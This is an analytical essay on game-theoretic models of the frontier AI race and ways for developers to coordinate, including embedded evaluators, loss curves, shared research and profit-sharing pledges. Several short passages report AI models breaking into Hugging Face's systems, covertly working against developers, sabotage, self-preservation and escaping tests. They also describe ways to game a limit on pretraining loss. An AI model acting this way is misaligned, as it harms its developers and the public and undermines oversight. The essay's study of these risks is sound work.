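Han and colleagues also find that developers in a long race can be too cautious, and that encouraging them to take more risk would sometimes raise welfare. But they measure welfare by the developers' own average payoffs, and the case for more risk would be weaker if a setback also harmed the public.

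Developers' beliefs about how long the race will last can matter as much as its true length. The earlier version warns that advertising AGI as imminent might speed up the race and reduce precautions. In 2026, the leading developers have large revenues to protect, as they would in a long race, but those that expect AI to transform its own development soon may act as if the race were short.

People do seem to reciprocate. Players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han tended to copy their rivals, and were more likely to choose Unsafe later if they had begun with it. To interpret these patterns, the researchers added a fourth strategy to the evolutionary model, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. When selection strongly favours the strategies that earn most, this new strategy does best at the middle level of risk, while conditional safety does best at the highest. Reciprocity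 can therefore sustain either an unsafe race or a safe one, depending on the first move. The evidence for these strategies is modest, however, because the model fitted the players' behaviour best when payoffs had little influence on which strategies spread.

### The "suicide region"

In the models above, enough danger makes rivals hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may do nothing of the kind. In this model, two players are close to being able to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

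- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The player should try to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π = 0.8, I = 10, V = 40 and D = 200. The leader's expected payoff is 32 − 40 − 10 = −18, and the follower's is −40. Each player would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from V = 12.5 to V = 62.5. If D doubles to 400, the upper end rises to 112.5 and the lower end doesn't change. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to changes in the payoffs, such as liability for the leader or a share of the prize for the follower.

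The problem is worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With D at 200, deploying first lowers its expected loss from disaster by 20. That is more than the cost of 10, so it should deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if the player doesn't. Suppose instead that the rival then deploys with probability x, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. When D is 200, holding back is worth −40x and deploying is worth −18, so holding back is better if x is below 45%. When D is 400, holding back is worth −80x and deploying is worth −58, so holding back is better if x is below about 73%. A larger disaster now makes restraint easier, as it does in the pacing model.

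Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing a race already under way from one that has not begun. A 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from an AI disaster outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan thinks this finding applies before the race starts, when players can still choose whether to join. But players already in a race can still slow down if they can observe and respond to each other. Tan's payoffs cover only the final decision to deploy and exclude an agreement in which both wait.

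*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a leading country that option, and derives how bad a disaster must be before self-interest alone favours a moratorium. The leader should keep to a moratorium that its rival is also keeping if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) × P / (1 − s) − 1

C is how bad a disaster would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. W is what the leader loses if its rival wins, P is the leader's chance of losing if both hold back, and s is the chance that a system built in a race is safe. B measures how much racing alone improves the leader's odds. When losing is worth nothing (W = 1), s is 90% and racing alone multiplies the leader's odds by 2.7 (B = 1), a leader with a 30% chance of losing should keep to the moratorium if a disaster would be at least 0.9 times as bad as winning would be good. If the race is even (P = 50%), the disaster has to be about 2.2 times as bad.

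## How developers can see what their rivals are doing

A developer that would hold back if its rivals did needs a way to tell whether they are holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms that are barely willing to slow down have to see each other's progress almost immediately. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to reveal more, first by giving outside evaluators access and then by publishing measurements that AI companies usually keep secret.

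### What needs to be visible

Safety effort is the most obvious thing for developers to look for in a rival. They need to know what the rival tests and whether bad results ever delay a release. Otherwise they can't tell whether it is careful or just lucky.

Internal capabilities also matter, since a developer that seems to be pacing itself may have a much stronger model it hasn't released. The speed of progress matters too, because a company that is six months behind but improving twice as fast as the leader will soon catch up.

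Evidence builds trust only if a careless developer would have trouble producing it. In one version of the running example, a developer should cooperate if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts out 50% sure, and then its rival gets a clean safety report. If 95% of careful developers would get such a report but only 30% of careless ones would, the developer should now be 76% sure, which is just enough. If 80% of careless developers would get one, it should be only 54% sure.

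### Opening up in small steps

Developers can't safely publish everything. Thieves could run a stolen model, and attackers could use a list of a company's security weaknesses. Details of training methods would help rivals catch up, including any that planned to cheat. Publishing results is usually safer than publishing methods, because a test score shows how capable a model is without revealing how to build it.

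Sharing even results has a drawback, because they show rivals where a company stands. A company that reveals a lot at once may get nothing in return, so it makes sense for rivals to share information a little at a time, each continuing only if the other does.

With the original payoffs of a = 10, b = −4, c = 12 and d = 2, a developer gains 2 points by cheating a cooperative rival, and the rival ends up 6 points worse off than if it had defected too. If the developers divide the same exchange into ten equal steps, cheating at any one step gains 0.2 points and leaves the rival 0.6 points worse off. If the rival then stops cooperating, the cheater loses 0.8 points at every remaining step, so cheating at the first step gains 0.2 points but loses 7.2 over the other nine.

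The last step is a problem because a developer that cheats at that point has no future disclosures to lose. If both developers know which step is last, each expects the other to cheat then, which removes the reason to cooperate at the ninth step, and so on back to the first. The exchange works better if it has no fixed end, as when developers promise to publish the same measurements for every new model. It also requires information that can be disclosed in parts, and a single idea that makes training much cheaper is hard to divide into ten.

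### Published risk reports

The simplest way for a developer to show its safety work is to write about it. Anthropic publishes risk reports with some passages redacted. In its August 2026 report, it admitted that its most concrete tests of automated research were becoming less useful, which a company that wanted only to look good would have left out.

Still, the developer decides which tests to run and what to report. Outside reviewers who rely on the company for information may also see only what it chooses to share. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. But a dishonest company could have given the same answers.

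Scoring companies on their disclosures encourages them to answer questions, but someone else has to find out whether the answers are true. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* uses an index that awards a point, for example, for disclosing the name of a company's web crawler and how websites can opt out of it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

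Evaluators used to do much of their testing on a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model could do serious damage while the company is using it internally, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on things a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during development, so a test before release would have come too late.

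Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would have them too. By late November, both companies had agreements with outside evaluators, but on different terms.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, and used it on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the public saw the conclusion but not the evidence for it.

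OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements give them some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Choosing the largest run is reassuring because it gives OpenAI less opportunity to pick one it expects to look good. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

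Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed publication terms. Six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company would notice, then publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for their conclusions, but it can't object to a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

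Apollo also faced limits on publishing what OpenAI employees told it. If an engineer mentioned that the company had skipped a test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to discuss limitations as essential to the agreement. The right is also valuable to rivals, because a refusal to confirm something is a warning.

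Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. The difference in access matters because someone has to decide the scope of an assessment before anyone knows where the problems are. An employee might come across a problem in a project that no evaluator had asked to see.

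An evaluator that works inside two rival companies could also help them trust each other without exchanging secrets. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In principle, it could tell each company whether the other was keeping a promise, without revealing the details. The companies would have to trust METR's judgment, and METR would have to be willing to report bad news about companies it depends on for access.

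Expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch, according to EconoTimes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. It proposes that developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. A claim such as "our monitors cover every training run" is easier to check than a general promise to be careful.

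### Counting computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than safety effort, at least in theory. If 100,000 chips each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Someone who knew the number of chips and how long they ran could estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model.

Outsiders can learn something about a company's chips from its purchases and electricity use. But the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and electricity use doesn't show which. To verify a limit on training, someone would need the company's records or access to its machines. An embedded evaluator could have both. A foreign rival is less likely to accept one, and Amodei says that any attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments must take the difficulty of verification seriously.

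Computing power is also an imperfect guide to capability, since developers can improve a model by having it reason for longer. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) points out that many planned laws were based on the assumption that progress would come mainly from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Caputo also cited evidence that gains from pretraining might be levelling off, but this now looks premature. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) finds the opposite in measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026. The measurements track how much a model learned in pretraining, regardless of how many chips it used, so they also reflect improvements in methods that a count of computing power would miss.

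### Pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026, and proposed that developers use them to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared standards was more urgent.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. After each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

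Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

- The three values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08.
- Their average, the loss, is 1.39.
- The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4.

On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it had given the three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, its loss would have been 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. OpenAI calls its figures "log-perplexity", another name for the loss.

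#### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's chart covers 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an internal model. OpenAI tested them on its own code, which it kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these losses use natural logarithms, as in the example, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1 and is approaching 2.

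Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from a loss of 0.76 to the range it expects to be transformative in about five to six months, compared with about three years or more at the old rate. The new trend covers less than a year, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

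Part of the change may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact, and OpenAI admits it had little test data.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and described this as "responding in kind". The curve runs from the first Claude model to Anthropic's latest internal ones, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Each company used its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, and can't tell from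 the curves which company is ahead.

This was a small reciprocal step of the kind that makes cheating unattractive. Each company revealed its rate of progress, including some information about unreleased models, but not its methods. Neither curve shows how much safety work the company does. Each company also measured its own models, so a suspicious rival would still want an evaluator to check. The disclosures could even encourage racing if a rival saw how fast OpenAI was improving and decided to speed up.

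### What loss leaves out

Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model much more capable with almost no change in its pretraining loss. Kaplan illustrates this with scores from Anthropic's own capability index, which is similar to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

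| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

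Rivals who watched only OpenAI's loss would have missed most of its progress for years. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet the best score by any company on Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise nearly twice as fast in April 2024.

This is why the two companies disagree about what to measure. Pachocki proposes common limits based on loss "and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) states that Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that the companies also disagree about the threshold at which developers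 should slow down.

The choice of measure would determine which models a limit stopped. A rule against losses below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, while a rule against scores above 140 on Anthropic's index would have stopped o1 and o3 but allowed GPT-4.5.

### How developers could get around a limit on loss

A company that publishes its model's loss normally wants the number to be low, but under a limit on how low loss could go, it would want the number to look high. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, and because −ln(0) is infinite, its loss would be infinite even though it could be extremely capable.

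Everyone would spot that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary research. A company might change how it divides text into tokens, or train its model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues think technical auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. A published number therefore can't replace an evaluator with access to the company. Kaplan says companies could also game capability scores, but at greater cost.

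A limit could also push effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practice tasks for rewards, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) shares the worry but suspects that Kaplan trusts the alignment measurements behind it too much.

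Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability scores at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. Such a limit might therefore cut the pace of progress by about half at most. The 95% confidence interval runs from a quarter to nearly two thirds.

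The real effect could be smaller, because these developers had no limit to work around. If pretraining had been closed off, they would have put more money and staff into reinforcement learning. Ivanov also isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The result does ease the worry that newer models may do better on OpenAI's chart just because they were trained on more code. In Ivanov's data, using web text instead of code made little difference.

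Companies could also keep improving their training methods without using the improvements, which Larsen and colleagues call an "overhang". A company that then broke the agreement could apply all the improvements to one model and quickly catch up to where it would have been without the agreement. Someone could also steal the improvements. Rivals who tracked only the loss of finished models wouldn't detect the improvements until that model appeared, so they would need to monitor research on training methods as well.

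Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on loss, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare, and developers could improve the rule as they found problems. They think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test to make the companies' numbers comparable. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party decide whether a company has kept to the limit, and Pachocki's post doesn't specify who that would be.

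## Sharing research, help and gains between rivals

A developer that watches its rivals closely can better judge whether they will cooperate, but it still has the same reasons to cut corners. Developers can weaken those reasons by giving one another research, warnings about threats, help, or part of the winner's profits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other options, including shared computing power for safety work and test models that companies build together. All of these arrangements have to comply with competition law.

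### Joint safety research

Much safety work is the same at every company, so developers that share it can be careful at lower cost. In the version of the running example where a = 10, b = −4, c = 8 and d = 2, the threshold is 0.75. If joint work saves a careful developer one point, a rises to 11 and b to −3, and the threshold falls to about 0.63. If a rival that cuts corners also stops contributing, only a rises, and the threshold falls to about 0.67.

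Some research produces a fix that anyone can add to a finished model for free. Careless developers would use it too, so all four payoffs rise by the same amount. Every system becomes safer, but the threshold stays at 0.75, so developers are no more willing to cooperate.

Askell and colleagues expect joint research to build trust as well, because companies learn what their rivals are working on and the researchers get to know each other. They suggest joint work on shared benchmarks, datasets for safety research, and defenses against fake media. In 2019 there was little active collaboration of this kind between institutions. One obstacle was that research ideas and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans.

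In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) mentioned a recent collaboration with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This research is well suited to sharing between rivals because they all need to catch misbehaving models and give away little by helping each other do it.

The main objection to sharing safety research is that it can also speed up capabilities. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, jointly developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgments about which of two behaviors was better. They were trying to solve the safety problem of giving systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race.

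In Fudenberg and Koh's example of their pacing model, if joint research raises the speed of safety progress, g, from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, falls from 1 to 0.8. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing then becomes the only equilibrium. But if the same research also makes better models more profitable, raising α from 2 to 2.5, the cutoff returns to 1 and racing is an equilibrium again. Rivals therefore have reason to start with work that is hard to turn into a product, such as tests for dangerous behavior.

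### Testing each other's models

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI simultaneously published the results of a joint evaluation in which they tested each other's public models. They used simulated scenarios to see whether the models would help with misuse, flatter users who were wrong, commit sabotage or try to preserve themselves. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

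This kind of testing mainly increases trust. A competitor has a strong incentive to look for flaws, so a good result from a competitor is more convincing than one from the company that built the model. The competitor might also exaggerate the flaws it finds, but it risks the same treatment in return. Because the companies published simultaneously, neither had to expose its flaws first.

The exercise covered only public models, though. A company that let a competitor test an unreleased model would reveal how far ahead or behind it was. Embedded evaluators can avoid this problem because they don't work for a competitor.

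The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies came close to a deal to stress-test each other's models. It suggests that OpenAI could return to the idea as it responds to fears among its employees and others.

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks, which means they started before Amodei published his call for pacing on September 12. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane compared this to cooperation among airlines. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment. The article gives no details of what the companies were sharing, so it is hard to know whether any payoffs had changed.

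Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, describes deep public suspicion of the companies' motives. This is understandable, since market leaders could use a safety agreement to protect themselves from competition. But the companies soon had a more specific plan. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that they hoped to launch a joint body by early 2027 to set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. If the body launches, each company will at least know which tests its rivals have promised to run.

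### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks, which covers three categories in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
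- threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help make biological weapons or to act autonomously

By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on requests that could help people carry out cyber or biological attacks. Its director told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

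Warnings like these can make cooperation more valuable. In the original example (a = 10, b = −4, c = 12, d = 2), no amount of trust makes cooperation worthwhile. If two careful developers exchange warnings worth 3 points to each, a rises to 13 and the threshold becomes 6/7, or about 0.86. This works only if a developer that cuts corners stops receiving the warnings. Otherwise, c rises to 15 and defecting is as tempting as before.

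Outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to the truth because, as Felstead notes, very little about how members share information is public. A member might be able to collect everyone else's warnings while contributing little.

Leaks are another worry, since a collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to attackers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its system is secure and protects members' intellectual property. Keeping the group small also helps, but it leaves out companies that could use the warnings, such as Hugging Face. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

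#### Accidents

A company has less reason to share news of its own accidents, which are embarrassing and might lead to lawsuits. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company typically tells an authority about an incident after it has happened. A model's ability to escape from a test might count as a capability of concern under the Forum's information-sharing agreement, but that agreement is voluntary.

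Official reporting rules don't reliably fill this gap. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The public learned of this and other recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. If rivals have to rely on the same sources, they may repeat one another's mistakes.

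#### A common opponent

The companies seem to find it easier to cooperate against outsiders. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Meserole points out that this copies the stronger model's capabilities but not its safeguards, so there is a safety reason to prevent it.

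Copying also helps competitors catch up cheaply, so each company has a commercial reason to stop it even if it cares nothing about safety. This cooperation therefore shows that the three companies can exchange sensitive information, but not that they would do so when it helped a rival and put them at a disadvantage.

### OpenAI's pledge to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went much further than exchanging warnings, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

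The model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how a runner-up could reduce the chance of disaster by dropping out of the race. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up and 0.6 ahead of the third team. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the runner-up drops out, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. The former runner-up's computing power and staff could widen the lead further.

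For a careful rival, the pledge increases trust and reduces exposure, because OpenAI promises not to take advantage of the rival's caution. The offer of help also increases the shared upside. But a rival that expects OpenAI to stop competing at a certain point has a reason to reach that point quickly. The pledge applies only to safety-conscious rivals, which should discourage rushing if OpenAI can tell which rivals are safety-conscious.

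The pledge was still in the charter in November 2025, when Felstead quoted it. In the seven years since making it, OpenAI had grown from a research nonprofit into one of the world's most valuable companies. It is much less certain that OpenAI would keep the pledge if it had to act on it, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close to AGI, careful enough, and ahead. A company that wanted to keep competing could always conclude that one of these conditions had not been met.

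A close race makes OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and help a rival harder to keep, though that is when the pledge would be most useful. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close enough that each could believe it will finish first. If OpenAI did stop, it would also have to explain to investors why it was giving staff time and computing power to a competitor. Its pledge doesn't bind Anthropic or Google to do the same for it. An agreement between several companies might be stronger, especially if outside evaluators decided when it applied.

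### Sharing the winnings

Developers could also agree to compensate one another. Suppose they sign a contract under which a developer that cuts corners while its rival is careful has to pay that rival 3 points. In the original example, b rises from −4 to −1 and c falls from 12 to 9, so a careful developer loses less to a careless one, and cheating a careful rival no longer pays. The trust threshold becomes

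p* = (2 − (−1)) / ((10 − 9) + (2 − (−1))) = 3/4

If the payment is t points, with t between 2 and 6, the threshold is (6 − t)/4. A payment of 2 points is too small to help, because the threshold is still 1. At 4 points the threshold is 0.5. Above 6 points, a developer should cooperate even with a rival that is certain to defect.

In this example, a fine of the same size would give the same threshold, but the contract keeps the money among the developers, so they may be more willing to agree to it. If both cut corners, however, neither owes the other anything. They still get 2 points each, and the contract does nothing for the public.

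Payments can also help when developers have unequal prospects. Suppose a leader expects 10 points if both developers are careful and 11 if neither is, because it is confident of winning a reckless race. The laggard expects 10 points if both are careful and 2 if neither is. Together they get 20 points if both are careful and only 13 if neither is, but the leader prefers that neither is. If the laggard agrees to pay the leader 3 points when both are careful, the leader gets 13 and the laggard 7, so both prefer joint care. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation becomes more likely in such cases if the developers can bargain.

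#### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a commitment, made in advance, to share extraordinary profits. Under the usual proposal, from the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and others, AI companies would give away a large share of any profits that amount to a substantial fraction of the world economy. Askell and colleagues suggest that agreements to distribute the gains from winning could make collective action problems less severe.

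The commitment costs little when a company makes it, since most companies will never earn that much. Companies also keep their ordinary profits, so they still have a reason to build useful products. But the money goes to humanity, not to the careful rival. The commitment therefore lowers c without raising b much. A careful winner also has to pay, just as a careless one does.

Suppose a lead is worth a great deal, so c is 40, and a clause requires companies to give away half of anything they earn above 10 points. The winner still keeps 25, more than the 10 it would get from joint care, so a developer that will meet its rival only once should defect. A clause that starts at 10 points can bring c down to 10 only if it takes everything above that level.

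The clause helps more in a repeated race. Under the grim trigger strategy, in which one defection ends cooperation permanently, the clause lowers the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation from 0.79 to 15/23, or about 0.65. A developer that values next year's points at 70% of this year's would therefore hold back with the clause but not without it.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was perhaps the closest thing to a windfall clause at a leading developer. From 2019, any profits above the cap were to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before its profits came near it. A company that had signed a similar promise with its rivals as well as its own nonprofit would have found it harder to change the terms, because the rivals would have had to agree.

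#### Making the winner pay

Even a binding contract might be hard to enforce once one side has won the race. The winner could hire better lawyers, claim it had been careful all along, or move assets to another country. A rival that has dropped out can no longer threaten to stop cooperating. A company with an AI system powerful enough to dominate the economy might even be able to ignore the courts.

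Doubts about payment weaken the contract from the start. If both developers think there is an 80% chance that a careless winner would pay the 3 points, the expected payment is 2.4 points, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.9. If they think the chance is two thirds or less, no realistic amount of trust is enough. With a 50% chance of payment, the contract would have to set the payment at 6 points to bring the threshold back to 0.75.

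Developers could reduce this problem by exchanging stakes in their future profits before they know who will win. Suppose each gives the other 20%. A careful developer whose rival cuts corners then gets 80% of −4 and 20% of 12, or −0.8. The careless rival gets 80% of 12 and 20% of −4, or 8.8. The payoffs don't change when both make the same choice, so the threshold is 2.8/4, or 0.7.

Google already owns a stake in Anthropic, though it bought the stake as an investment and not as part of a safety agreement. If rivals owned more of each other, the threshold would fall further, but they would also have less reason to compete on price and quality, which competition authorities would probably notice. Shares also protect a careful developer only if the winner still has to pay its shareholders.

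## Promises that depend on rivals: safety policies and the 2026 calls to slow down

Unlike a contract or a profit-sharing deal, a promise to be careful doesn't require another party's agreement, and most frontier developers have made one. These promises differ in what happens if a rival is careless, and in 2026 that difference became central to the argument about slowing down.

### Unilateral, conditional and threshold promises

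A unilateral promise to be careful holds whatever anyone else does. Under the original payoffs (a = 10, b = −4, c = 12, d = 2), which form a prisoner's dilemma, a rival that believes the promise still does better by cutting corners, because it gets 12 instead of 10. The developer that kept its word gets −4. If c is 8, the game is a stag hunt and the promise is enough, because the rival no longer fears being let down and does best by being careful too.

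Under a conditional promise, a developer is careful only as long as its rival is. With the original payoffs, a rival that cuts corners can expect 2 points instead of 12, because the developer will stop being careful too. This protects the developer and removes the profit from exploiting it, provided the developer has at least a 20% chance of noticing the rival's carelessness, the same minimum as for a pause between two countries with these payoffs. The promise also has to bind the developer that makes it, which could otherwise gain 2 points by cheating a careful rival. If two developers each promise to be careful once the other is, both can keep their promises without ever being careful.

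A threshold promise avoids that stalemate because it takes effect for everyone at once when enough parties have signed. In the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, American states agree to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the member states together hold a majority of all electors.

Suppose two developers would both cut corners without a pledge, and the pledge binds them only if both sign. A developer that signs gets 10 points if its rival also signs and 2 if the rival doesn't. A developer that refuses gets 2 either way, so it would never be worse off for signing.

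With more developers, the outcome depends heavily on how many must sign before a pledge takes effect. Suppose there are five, and each one's care lowers its own payoff by 6 points and gives each of the other four 3 points. If all five are careful, each gains 4 × 3 − 6 = 6 points. A pledge that takes effect at four signatures guarantees each signatory at least 3 points, but a fifth developer that stays out gets 12. If the pledge needs all five signatures, no developer can free-ride, but any one of them can block it.

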